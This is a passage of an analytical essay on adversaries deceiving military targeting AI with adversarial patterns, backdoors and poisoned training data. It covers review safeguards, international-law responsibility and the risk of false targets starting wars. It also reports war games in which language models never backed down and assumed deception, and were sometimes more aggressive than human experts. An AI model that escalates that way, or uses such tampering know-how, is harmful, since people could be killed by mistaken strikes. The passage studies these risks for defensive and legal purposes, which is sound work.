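Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think about a decision before they receive the AI's advice, or giving the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but its participants were planning healthy meals. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments already had to answer before they received advice. Holbrook's participants still abandoned most of their answers when the robot's advice contradicted them, so forming an opinion first isn't enough if the same person can then change it.

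A deployer could instead give the picture to a second analyst who doesn't know what the AI reported. The analyst's answer could not be changed afterward, and if it differed from the AI's, the strike would stop until somebody obtained better evidence. None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, but an example with invented numbers shows what it might achieve.

A detector reports 100 targets, of which 60 are real launchers, 20 are civilian lorries with adversarial patterns and 20 are good dummies. A reviewer who sees the AI's labels spends five minutes on each report and approves 95% of the launchers, 30% of the lorries and 90% of the dummies. A second analyst then spends ten minutes on each target the reviewer approved, and approves 90% of those launchers, 5% of those lorries and 90% of those dummies.

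| Review | Launchers approved | Lorries approved | Dummies approved | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| One reviewer who sees the AI's label | 57 | 6 | 18 | 8.3 |
| The same reviewer and a second analyst who doesn't | 51.3 | 0.3 | 16.2 | 21.8 |

The second analyst stops nearly all the remaining strikes on civilian lorries but very few of those on dummies. The second review adds 13.5 hours of work, and the analyst wrongly rejects strikes on about six real launchers. The extra time is probably worth it for a deployer trying to avoid killing civilians, but may not be for one that mainly wants to save ammunition.

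The example assumes that the two people's errors are independent, which would be wrong if both looked at the same outdated picture. A second analyst at Minab would have needed a recent picture. The request itself can also reveal the AI's assessment, because an analyst who receives only pictures of suspected targets knows that each one has been flagged. The deployer could hide this by mixing in an equal number of pictures of ordinary places, which would take another 13.5 hours in the example.

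The second analyst also shouldn't have learned the job from the same AI. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic error after they stopped using it. An analyst who has spent months looking at a detector's labels might likewise repeat its mistakes on a picture shown without a label.

### Planted false targets

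Reviewers who rarely see false targets may stop looking for them. A deployer can counter this by secretly adding false targets to the reviewers' work and telling them afterwards which ones they approved. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. The planted targets should include patterned civilian vehicles, convincing dummies and outdated records, because a reviewer who catches one kind may miss another. These targets must stay in a training system, or behind a block that stops them from ever reaching a weapon.

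Planted targets also show how often reviewers approve a false report, although this takes many trials. If a reviewer rejects all of 20 planted targets, the true approval rate for targets like these could still be as high as 14%. If the reviewer rejects all of 60, it could still be as high as about 5%. At five minutes each, 60 planted targets take a reviewer five hours. The deployer also has to count how many real targets the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would score perfectly on the planted ones.

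### Authority to delay

A reviewer who suspects deception often needs a new picture or a call to another unit, and has to be able to hold the strike in the meantime. Using the losses C_FP and C_FN from the threshold rule, waiting is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × r × C_FP > p × e × C_FN

Here p is the probability that the target is real, r is the share of false targets that the extra check would catch, and e is the chance that a real target escapes during the delay.

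Suppose a reported launcher is 90% likely to be real and, if real, has a 30% chance of driving away before the reviewer can complete a check that catches 80% of false targets. If hitting civilians is ten times as bad as letting a launcher escape, waiting for the check prevents an expected loss equivalent to 0.8 launchers and causes one of 0.27, so the reviewer should wait. If the only danger is wasting a missile on a dummy in an empty field, and the missile is worth a tenth of a launcher, waiting prevents an expected loss of only 0.008, so the reviewer should approve the strike.

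Reviewers usually have time for the most careful checks when a target is fixed, as long as commanders don't set a daily quota or treat each delay as a failure. If the school in Minab had really been a naval building, waiting a day for a new satellite picture might have given the people inside time to leave, but the building would still have been there.

A right to delay is of little use if a reviewer has to justify every refusal but can approve with one click. The deployer could require a recent picture and a written reason for each approval, and treat a missing answer as a refusal. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, notes that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit even after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Such a pause wouldn't have saved the children in Minab, but it could stop the same faulty records from causing another strike.

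Some defensive weapons, such as the Patriot, leave almost no time for human review. Amoroso and colleagues say that purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, are generally uncontroversial because they protect people by reacting faster than a human could. With weapons this fast, people have to make their judgements earlier, when they decide what the system may attack, where, and for how long.

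## Who is legally responsible for the harm?

When an adversary tricks a military AI into seeing a false target and no sensor or reviewer catches the error, the deployer's weapon does the killing even though the adversary caused the mistake. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, puts its strictest duties on the side that carries out an attack. Jonathan Kwik warns that if each side can plausibly call the other the attacker, both may fail to take the precautions that protect civilians. No treaty deals specifically with adversarial inputs. Kwik is on a team drafting a manual on how international law applies to AI in warfare, a project due to run until 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*.

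### The rules on attacks

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel haven't joined it, but many of its rules are also customary law, which binds all states.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids a force from attacking a real military target if the civilian harm it expects is excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. For instance, a missile launcher is a lawful target, but bombing it would probably be unlawful if the bomb would also destroy a crowded hospital next to it.

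Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Precautions against the effects of attacks are the steps that the side that may come under attack must take, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under its control, for example by keeping its launchers out of crowded districts. Both sides must also take constant care to spare civilians in all their military operations, not only attacks.

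If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, AP I requires the attacker to treat that person as one. It contains a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. An adversarial input can stop the presumption from applying by removing the operator's doubt, because an operator who sees a confidence score of 0.95 may feel sure. But a deployer who knows that the enemy uses such inputs has reason to doubt even a high score.

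### Why a disguised bus isn't perfidy

AP I permits ruses of war, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make it act recklessly, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that trust. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy. Sean Price, in a 2020 article for the Harvard National Security Journal, explains that soldiers who expect such tricks won't trust an offer to surrender. Because of the ban, soldiers also know that an enemy may not lawfully exploit their respect for civilians to kill them.

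An adversary who makes a bus look like a tank doesn't commit perfidy, even if every passenger dies, because perfidy means inviting the enemy to trust that something is protected, and this disguise invites an attack. The disguise may still be unlawful, because a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule of IHL. If the adversary wants the passengers dead, it may violate the ban on attacking civilians. If it only wants the deployer to waste a missile, it may still violate the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. A pattern that makes a barrel in an empty desert look like a tank breaks neither rule, because it endangers no civilians.

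AP I requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas. This rule may not cover dummies, because a plywood tank may not be a military objective. But a plywood tank beside a school can draw the same bomb as a real one, and an adversary who puts it there must still take constant care to spare civilians.

Tricking an army into firing on its own soldiers isn't perfidy either, because IHL gives armed forces no protection against fratricide. *Scenario 15*, a hypothetical case from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies this point to a hacker who swaps the two armies' symbols on the enemy's digital map. The enemy's pilots then call off an air strike because the advancing troops seem to be their own. AP I also restricts the use of an enemy's flags, uniforms and insignia, but lawyers disagree about whether this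 covers symbols on a screen. The disagreement matters when an adversary makes its own troops look friendly, but not when it only makes the deployer's tanks look like the adversary's, because that doesn't use the deployer's insignia.

### When the adversary becomes the attacker

Under AP I, an attack is an act of violence "against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. Handing out a plastic turtle isn't violent in itself, but lawyers widely accept that an act can be an attack because of its violent effects. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, several states, including the United States and Norway, also count foreseeable indirect effects, such as the death of intensive-care patients after a cyber operation cuts off a hospital's electricity.

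If the adversary counts as an attacker, it must verify targets and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. If it doesn't, Kwik explains, it need not make that judgment about civilian harm, but it must still take constant care and may not use an adversarial input that will obviously make a weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street.

The Oslo Manual, a non-binding set of rules that a group of experts published in 2020, makes a hacker who seizes control of a weapon responsible for how it is then used, according to the degree and duration of that control. If two sides are fighting over control of the weapon, it may be impossible to hold either responsible. A hacker who interferes with a weapon without taking control of it is responsible for the consequences if they knowingly or intentionally direct it at a chosen target or type of target, or if they intend it to hit civilians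 or strike indiscriminately. But if the hacker merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, Kwik reads the Manual as leaving the legal duties of an attacker with the deployer. The hacker may then have breached only the duties to take constant care and to protect civilians from the effects of attacks.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, calls some kinds of interference a "parry", meaning that they redirect violence away from its intended object. According to Kwik, Boothby's view is that a defender who parries doesn't take on the attacker's duties, because the defender isn't using the weapon as its own. But a defender who effectively decides what the weapon hits is doing more than parrying.

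In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby sees a strong argument that a defender becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to harm the enemy. If the defender only deflects the weapon, without directing it at another target, this may be difficult to call an attack. Boothby expects many cases between these two to be hard to classify. Most adversarial inputs are such cases, because they influence what a weapon does without giving the defender full control.

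Under Kwik's proposed test, the adversary is the attacker if it intends the violence or could reasonably foresee the harm. The table applies all three approaches to Kwik's categories and shows which side would have the attacker's duties. The Manual's rule concerns hackers, so applying it to printed patterns is an analogy.

| What the adversary wants | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|
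| Military false positive: to hit the deployer's forces | Adversary | Adversary, if it effectively chose the target | Adversary |
| Civilian false positive: to hit civilians | Adversary | Adversary, if it effectively chose the target | Adversary |
| Agnostic false positive: to draw fire elsewhere, with the intent to cause indiscriminate strikes | Adversary | Unclear | Adversary |
| Agnostic false positive: to draw fire elsewhere, while only foreseeing indiscriminate strikes | Deployer | Probably deployer | Adversary |
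| Agnostic false positive: to draw fire elsewhere, with no foreseeable harm | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

Causing a military false positive can be lawful. Suppose Beta uses a backdoor to make one of Alpha's autonomous tanks fire at another. Beta is the attacker under all three approaches, but it is allowed to attack enemy tanks. It must take the same precautions as if it had fired the gun itself, so it shouldn't activate the backdoor while the second tank is driving through a crowded market.

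In his earlier Lieber Institute essay, Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles, a civilian false positive, was itself an attack by Beta, carried out through Alpha's guns. It violated the ban on making civilians the object of attack. Beta would also be the attacker under the Oslo Manual's approach, and under Boothby's if the pattern gave Beta enough influence over whom the guns shot.

The approaches differ on agnostic false positives. Suppose Beta makes Alpha's drones fire at barrels, trees and parked cars while its own column escapes. Beta may have no reason to expect anyone to be hurt in open country, but in a city it can foresee that some shots will kill civilians, even if it doesn't want them to. The Oslo Manual would leave the attacker's duties with Alpha unless Beta intended the strikes to be indiscriminate, and Boothby would probably treat Beta's act as a parry. Kwik would treat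 Beta as the attacker, so Beta would have to consider whether the attack was indiscriminate and take all feasible steps to reduce the danger to civilians.

Kwik departs from the Manual because even a careful deployer may not be able to notice an adversarial pattern before the weapon fires. Placing the attacker's duties only on the deployer would exempt the side that knew about the danger. He also finds it peculiar to decide who the attacker is by whether the harm was intended or only foreseen, a distinction more common in criminal law.

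Kwik proposes the test only for countermeasures that exploit AI, but the same argument seems to apply to ordinary decoys. If foreseeable harm makes an adversarial pattern an attack, it is hard to explain why a dummy tank in a village isn't one, since the adversary who puts it there can also foresee that it may draw a bomb. Lawyers have traditionally treated the dummy as a ruse and the side that drops the bomb as the attacker. Kwik treats adversarial patterns differently because the AI's deployer can't detect them, yet a good dummy can deceive a human reviewer who would have noticed a pattern on a lorry.

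Legal responsibility may also depend on whose civilians are in danger. In CCDCOE's hypothetical case, a state hacks an incoming missile, which then hits a neighbourhood on its own territory. CCDCOE concludes that the hacking isn't an attack, because the violence isn't "against the adversary", even when the state deliberately steers the missile towards its own people. The hacking may instead violate their right to life under human rights law, which continues to apply in war. Tsvetelina van Benthem, in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), similarly argues that sending a missile back at the enemy is an attack, but that redirecting it at people under one's own control raises questions about how IHL and human rights law fit together.

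Kwik's categories don't depend on whose civilians are hit. This doesn't matter in the turtle example, because Alpha controls the town, and AP I's rules on attacks apply to a state's own territory when the enemy holds it. But suppose Beta hangs patterned banners on blocks of flats in a city it controls to make Alpha's drones bomb the flats. Kwik would call this an attack by Beta, while on CCDCOE's reading it would be a human rights violation but not an attack. MI5's false reports about the V-1s would raise the same problem today, because they put British civilians at risk.

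### Delays, hidden outputs and human choices

Foreseeability is harder to judge when the harm comes long after the tampering. Suppose Beta poisons the training data of one of Alpha's weapons so that the weapon becomes quicker to fire, but Alpha won't use it until next month. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to expect Beta to estimate civilian casualties, because Alpha will decide whether, where and how to use the weapon. Beta may have failed to take constant care, but it probably isn't the attacker. The delay also gives Alpha time to check the weapon.

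If Beta had planted a backdoor instead, it could see who was nearby and choose when to show the trigger. Kwik therefore considers backdoors the kind of tampering most likely to count as an attack. Some other tampering may also have predictable victims. In one of his examples, a weapon protects convoys from ambush, and the adversary makes it less accurate in cities. The adversary can expect civilians to be hit, though it can't know exactly when. Delay alone therefore shouldn't stop tampering from counting as an attack if the adversary knows how the deployer will use the weapon.

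An adversary may also be unable to see the output of the deployer's model. Kwik raises this problem using the example of the sunglasses that make a tank label soldiers as Red Cross staff. The soldiers can see that the tank doesn't fire, but they can't see why. This could matter in a perfidy case, where a court would have to decide whether they meant to claim protection. For a false positive, the exact label matters less than whether the adversary expected the weapon to fire.

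Suppose Beta hands out patterned bags to distract Alpha's guns, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the pattern works on Alpha's latest model. If it works, 100 people carrying the bags will die. Most likely nobody will die, but the expected number of deaths is five. Kwik doesn't set a probability above which harm becomes foreseeable, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about this case. If Beta wants to kill the people with the bags, the low probability doesn't matter, because an attack still counts as one if it fails. Once the guns have shot the first person carrying a bag, Beta can no longer claim that it didn't know the pattern worked.

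Decision-support systems raise a different problem, because a person decides whether to act on their output. Kwik's essay discusses an adversary who corrupts a language model so that it gives an operator bad targeting advice. The corrupted advice isn't the immediate cause of the harm, since the operator could have ignored it. Kwik therefore asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the advice, and whether the adversary could foresee that the operator would.

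The experiments on following AI advice suggest that the adversary could often foresee the operator's approval, though perhaps less often with operators like the West Point cadets. An adversary who learns that the deployer's staff approve nearly every recommendation would struggle to argue that an approval was unexpected. If the operator approved a strike without looking at a clear picture of a bus, the deployer may have failed to take precautions, but the adversary may still be responsible for making the bus look like a target to the AI.

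By contrast, Kwik would blame a tank crew that obeyed an enemy's radio message to fire at its own side. The crew could have recognised such a crude trick, so its mistake was much easier to prevent. Kwik admits that the test may give no clear answer for drone swarms. An adversary who sends false messages to a few drones can change how the whole swarm behaves, possibly in ways neither side could have predicted.

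### What the deployer still owes

The deployer keeps some duties even if the adversary is the attacker. Under AP I, one side's violations don't release the other from its obligations to civilians. Kwik compares this to the use of human shields. An enemy who surrounds a depot with civilians breaks the law, but the side attacking the depot still may not kill an excessive number of them. Likewise, a deployer can't ignore adversarial patterns just because the enemy had no right to use them.

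Before fielding a new weapon, a party to AP I must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. A backdoored weapon could pass a good-faith review because it works normally until somebody shows it the trigger. Kwik thinks it would be easier to find a violation if the deployer had recklessly approved a model trained on unsafe data than if a skilled adversary had defeated reasonable safeguards. Commanders can normally trust the review, but they must watch for signs that the enemy has compromised the weapon.

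The deployer may also have to protect its weapons from tampering. Kwik cites Boothby's view that a force must do everything feasible to protect its systems from known cyber interference that would make them indiscriminate. CCDCOE thinks the duty to take precautions could include securing a missile against hackers, but found no explicit state practice to confirm this. No force can block every attack, and the duty would cover only feasible measures.

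Once the weapon is in use, the deployer has to monitor it and intervene if it endangers civilians. If the deployer is the attacker, AP I also explicitly requires it to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. In the turtle case, Alpha might have seen the first death as an isolated error. After several deaths, it could have recognised that the guns were shooting unarmed people, even if it didn't know about the turtles. If Alpha could have switched the guns off at that point and didn't, it would share responsibility for the later deaths. If all the deaths happened within seconds, it may have had no chance to stop them.

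Kwik limits deployers' responsibility to adversarial inputs that they could foresee and identify. This limit should protect deployers less over time. Researchers published the method behind the real turtle in 2017, so a deployer who has never considered such an attack can't easily call it unforeseeable. But a deployer who knows that such patterns exist may still not be able to recognise a new one.

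### Honest mistakes and war crimes

A state can be responsible for a violation even if none of its soldiers committed a war crime. CCDCOE says a simple error of judgement isn't enough to breach the duty to verify a target. But a state may breach it by relying on flawed intelligence when it had the means to identify the target precisely, even if it honestly believed the target was military. According to press accounts of the Minab strike, officers didn't check newer pictures of the school that were available, which raises the question of whether the state breached this duty.

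The deployer's responsibility is less clear if it was careless but its carelessness didn't cause the deaths. In one of CCDCOE's hypothetical incidents, a state mistakenly aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood. Its enemy, unaware of the mistake, hacks the missile and steers it at the same neighbourhood to accuse the state of a war crime. On one interpretation, the state that launched the missile didn't violate the duty to take precautions, because the hacking, rather than its own mistake, caused the deaths. This defence would seldom help a deployer whose detector mistook a bus for a tank. If better monitoring or a second look would have prevented the strike, the deployer's carelessness contributed to the deaths.

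War crimes have a stricter mental requirement. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person commits the war crime of attacking civilians by intentionally directing an attack against them. An operator who fires at a bus believing it is a tank doesn't have this intent, even if the belief was careless, but the adversary in a civilian false positive does. The Rome Statute also covers crimes a person commits through somebody else, whether or not that person is guilty. This could apply to an adversary who tricks an innocent operator, but the sentry guns had no operator who chose to fire. Boothby leaves open whether the perpetrator in such a case is the person who deployed the weapon or the one who interfered with it, and writes that the answer may depend on the kind of interference.

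An agnostic adversary may escape conviction even if it counts as the attacker under Kwik's test. The Rome Statute normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, so awareness of a risk isn't enough. AP I's list of war crimes requires wilful conduct, which courts have interpreted to include recklessness, so the verdict could depend on which court hears the case.

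The adversary's intent may also be difficult to prove, especially if the adversary removes the pattern after the strike. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technical evidence. A backdoor gives the adversary so much control over the weapon's behaviour that it almost certainly wanted the result. A pattern optimised to produce the label "rifle" and then given to shoppers would also be strong evidence of intent. Most of the other evidence is in the deployer's records. A deployer that doesn't keep them may be unable to show that anybody deceived its weapon, and may look solely responsible for the deaths.

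### Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

Adversarial inputs that make a target look legally protected raise the question of whether perfidy requires deceiving a human. In 2024, Kwik favored the view that it does, because a machine only executes its programming and can't be fooled. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if the false label led a human operator to cancel a strike. Experts had already disagreed about this in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A majority of them thought that deceiving a computer system could be enough. Price sides with the minority, because AP I's definition refers to what an adversary believes, and computers don't have beliefs.

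In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue that deceiving a machine can be perfidy. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits the codes of a medical transport. The enemy's AI system holds its fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. They reason that the system relied on the signal in the sense that matters, because the signal made it act as the law requires towards a medical convoy. They limit the argument to deceptions that people deliberately plan and that lead to human harm.

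Their main reason is practical. If such deception were lawful, the armed forces that programmed their weapons most carefully to spare ambulances would be the easiest to deceive. They would then have an incentive to make their weapons ignore protective signals, and more weapons might fire at real ambulances. Price had argued in 2020 that other rules already regulate deception through computer systems, including the absolute ban on misusing the red cross and other recognised emblems. But that ban may not cover an adversarial pattern that a machine classifies as a medical convoy when a person would see only random noise.

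## Could a false target start or widen a war?

The law on attacks and perfidy applies once two sides are fighting, but a false target could also make a weapon fire while they are still at peace. Leys (2020) studied this danger in what he calls a crisis, a period of high tension in which rival states step up their military activity but neither has attacked the other. There is no public case of an adversary starting a war by deceiving a military AI. The evidence consists of hypothetical scenarios, war games, and real deceptions that involved no AI and led to no shooting.

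*Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could contribute to the start of a war. An automated defence could begin the fighting by itself, or leaders could act on a prediction or recommendation from a decision-support system. A false target could lead to war in either way, but leaders would have more chances to prevent it in the second case.

### Geese on the radar

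In the mid-1950s, an American early-warning system reported a flock of geese as an apparent Soviet missile launch. Someone in the chain of command apparently had the presence of mind not to order a response. Leys adds that Mikhail Gorbachev later kept a sculpture of a goose in his Moscow office as a reminder of the danger of trusting a computer's interpretation of a crisis.

The geese set off the alarm by accident, but an adversary who wanted to cause one deliberately would do best to wait for a crisis, when people are more willing to believe it. Suppose a warning system raises an alarm in 99% of real attacks and on 1% of days without one. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, an alarm is only about 1% likely to be real. In a crisis, when officers put the chance at one in 20, the same alarm is 84% likely to be real.

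The 84% figure applies when false alarms have only ordinary causes, such as geese. If an adversary can set off an alarm on half of the days without an attack, an alarm in the same crisis is only about 9% likely to be real. Officers who don't suspect deception would still act as if it were 84% likely to be real.

They may also have no time to think if the alarm comes from a fast automated defence. Leys imagines a missile-defence battery near a disputed border that mistakes a rival's routine air patrol for a missile, as Patriot batteries did with friendly jets in Iraq in 2003. Those mistakes killed friendly forces in a war that had already begun, but one at the border could start a war.

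### A radar on a school roof

An adversary or a third party could also cause the false alarm. Leys's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar signals and dives onto their source without human approval. He cites a military study that found Hamas fired rockets from places such as schools and hospitals in the 2014 Gaza war to provoke return fire. A rocket fired from a school would support an Israeli claim of self-defence. In Leys's scenario, Hamas instead puts a targeting radar on the school's roof, so that a Harpy attacks before anyone has fired.

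The Harpy would correctly detect a radar but wrongly treat its signal as the start of an attack. A human pilot who detects that an enemy missile system has locked on may sometimes lawfully fire first, because an attack may already be in progress. But a radar gives the same signal even if nobody intends to use it with a missile.

The Harpy would blow itself up, probably along with the radar, so Israel couldn't prove that the signal existed unless another Israeli unit had recorded it. Investigators would find a bombed school and the remains of an Israeli drone.

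The scenario depends on poor decisions by the deployer, which would have to send the drone over a populated area in peacetime with permission to attack any radar of the right type. A no-strike list that included the school could stop the attack, if the drone checked it. The adversary would also need to know roughly when a drone would pass. Leys calls the scenario conceivable but gives no example of it happening.

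### From the first shot to a reply

Leaders first have a chance to stop before any shot is fired, when they decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon and what it may attack. But Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official cited by Leys, argues that countries normally reluctant to use autonomous weapons may do so in a crisis to keep their soldiers out of danger.

How easily a country can overlook an attack depends partly on what was hit. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had done it by mistake. The American public would have found that explanation much harder to accept if the shot had killed a crew.

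In the argument over blame that follows, the deployer may say that somebody deceived its weapon, and the victims' government may call this a lie. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a 2025 report by a Harvard study group, warns that AI makes responsibility harder to establish because a system can act without human oversight. Leaders can still calm the crisis by calling each other, sharing the weapon's records, or agreeing to wait for an investigation.

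Pressure at home may leave leaders little time for this. Leys expects a public that believes it is the victim of unlawful violence to be more belligerent. He draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders may choose war when they think backing down would hurt them more at home. Accusing a rival on the first day makes it more politically damaging for a government to back down later, so delaying the accusation can make backing down easier.

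After a mistaken attack, people usually decide whether to strike back, and that decision is the last chance to stop the fighting. That chance disappears if both sides use automated weapons that respond to each other. In 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another helped to wipe about 9% off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. The index recovered most of the loss within an hour, but an exchange of fire between two automated forces could kill people before either government knew it had begun.

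### War games about a misfire

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond after an AI weapon kills the wrong people. The researchers put 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained, but neither significantly affected the recommendations.

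The fictional president then used the weapon regardless of what the teams had advised, and it misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams' next choices depended on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo. This suggests a misfire is most dangerous when one government already wants a confrontation. But the teams knew the weapon had failed, and they represented the country that had fired it. The experiment doesn't show what people would do if their own side had been hit and they didn't know why.

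Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing a Chinese military leader in a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. Players had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated a fleet's defences and had been 95% accurate in tests. All the groups insisted that a person approve each shot, but in the script the system still malfunctioned and killed Americans. American politicians then demanded retaliation, US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and the US president came close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan. The designers wrote these consequences in advance, so they are the designers' prediction rather than a result of the players' choices.

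Neither game included deception. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to the problem of disputed blame. In it, three language models played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident. A government whose weapon fired at a false target would be in a similar position, because it would know that it hadn't meant to attack, but the other side would see only the attack.

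In Payne's games, no model gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. In its written reasoning, one model considered whether its rival's inconsistent signals came from deception or poor impulse control, and concluded that it should assume deception. Human leaders who reasoned this way would treat an accident as an attack.

Other AI players have been more restrained. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The AI players surprised them by avoiding war for several turns, although there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes, and conclude that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate. Such games are also a poor guide to how human leaders would act. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models matched the experts on only about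 half of the possible actions and could be more aggressive.

### Force used by mistake

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. Lawyers disagree about whether it may ever strike first. Leys assumes that it may if it meets the nineteenth-century *Caroline* standard, under which the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate.

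A sincere belief that an attack is coming isn't enough to justify force in self-defense. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms that the test of necessity is "strict and objective". If there was no attack, force wasn't necessary to stop one, however convincing the false alarm was. A state whose weapon fires at a false target in peacetime can therefore expect to be held responsible, even if a careful commander would have made the same mistake. The rules on targeting during a war leave more room for honest errors.

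Leys expects autonomous weapons to make the test courts apply still more objective, because courts can question a soldier about their beliefs but can't question a weapon in the same way. The state claiming self-defence also has to prove the facts, so it has a reason to record as much as possible about what its weapons detect.

The deployer could also argue that the shot wasn't its own act because an adversary had hacked or deceived the weapon. Leys says a state would have an interest in claiming this, but doesn't say whether a court should accept it. If courts accepted it too readily, states could also use it to escape responsibility for atrocities their weapons cause in war.

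The country that was hit may not have a right to shoot back either. The right to self-defence arises after an "armed attack", and in 1986 the ICJ held that sending armed bands into another country could be one but supplying weapons to such bands was not. Leys suggests that a shot nobody ordered might be treated like supplying weapons. The comparison is weak, because the court was discussing weapons given to somebody else, and in 2003 it left open whether mining a single warship could be an armed attack. Better support comes from a decision about the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which held that small border clashes between infantry weren't armed attacks even if people died. If a court treated one misfire in the same way, the victims' government could demand compensation but couldn't lawfully reply with force.

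Leys also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", under which a state would pay for harm its autonomous weapons caused without having to accept moral blame. He thinks this could help both governments back down.

### Absorbing the first blow

Leys proposes that in a crisis, a swarm of autonomous drones should have to take the first hit before firing, unless waiting would endanger people. If a missile system's radar locks onto the swarm, the drones would be allowed to dodge but not to shoot until a missile has exploded. A swarm can keep operating after losing some of its drones, and no one dies when a drone is destroyed.

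Waiting for a missile launch before firing would be an effective defence against a false radar lock, because no missile follows a false lock. Suppose radars lock onto a swarm of 100 drones 20 times during a crisis, and only two of the locks lead to a missile. If each missile destroys 5% to 10% of the original swarm, as in Leys's example, the swarm would lose 10 to 20 drones by waiting. Firing at every lock might save those drones, but it would also mean 18 attacks on people who hadn't fired.

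The rule protects less against an adversary who exploits its exception for human life. If a false target seems to threaten a town instead of a swarm, the drones may fire first. The Harpy on its own has no swarm to absorb a loss. If its software judged that the radar on the school was guiding a missile towards civilians, the rule would allow the strike.

For such cases, Leys proposes an "orange box", named after the flight recorders on airliners. Before firing in anticipation of an attack, the weapon would send its sensor data and a record of its decision to a friendly system. Israel could then show that a radar signal had come from the roof. But the record wouldn't show who put the radar there, and an adversary might jam the transmission. Designers would have to decide whether the weapon may still fire if it can't send its data.

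His other two proposals deal with weapons that have lost contact with their commanders. In 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans because they didn't know that their governments had already signed a peace treaty. An underwater drone could keep fighting after a ceasefire for the same reason. Leys suggests a very-low-frequency radio signal to indicate whether the war is still going on, and a timer that returns the drone to a defensive setting if it receives no signal for, say, 72 hours. Neither would help the drone recognise a false target, but in its defensive setting it wouldn't search for ships to attack, so a decoy would have to look like an immediate threat to provoke an attack.

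### A third party that wants a war

During the Cold War, some strategists feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they called catalytic war. It never happened, and many considered it unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made it more plausible, since a third party may now be able to provoke a nuclear war without having a nuclear weapon.

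The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, which Johnson based on that article, describes a real case in which a false report reached a nuclear-armed government. In 2016, a website published an invented story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. The hoax fooled the minister, but his reply on Twitter was far less serious than a missile launch.

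In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios, a third party floods social media and open-source intelligence sites with fake satellite pictures during a crisis. The pictures seem to show State A moving its mobile nuclear launchers. State B can't tell whether they are real, comes under pressure from its generals, and strikes first. State B could check with its own satellite, but finding no launchers wouldn't prove the pictures were fake, because mobile launchers are designed to move and hide.

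Johnson also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party deceives both states and each blames the other. Two separate alarms might seem to confirm that a war is starting, even though the third party caused both.

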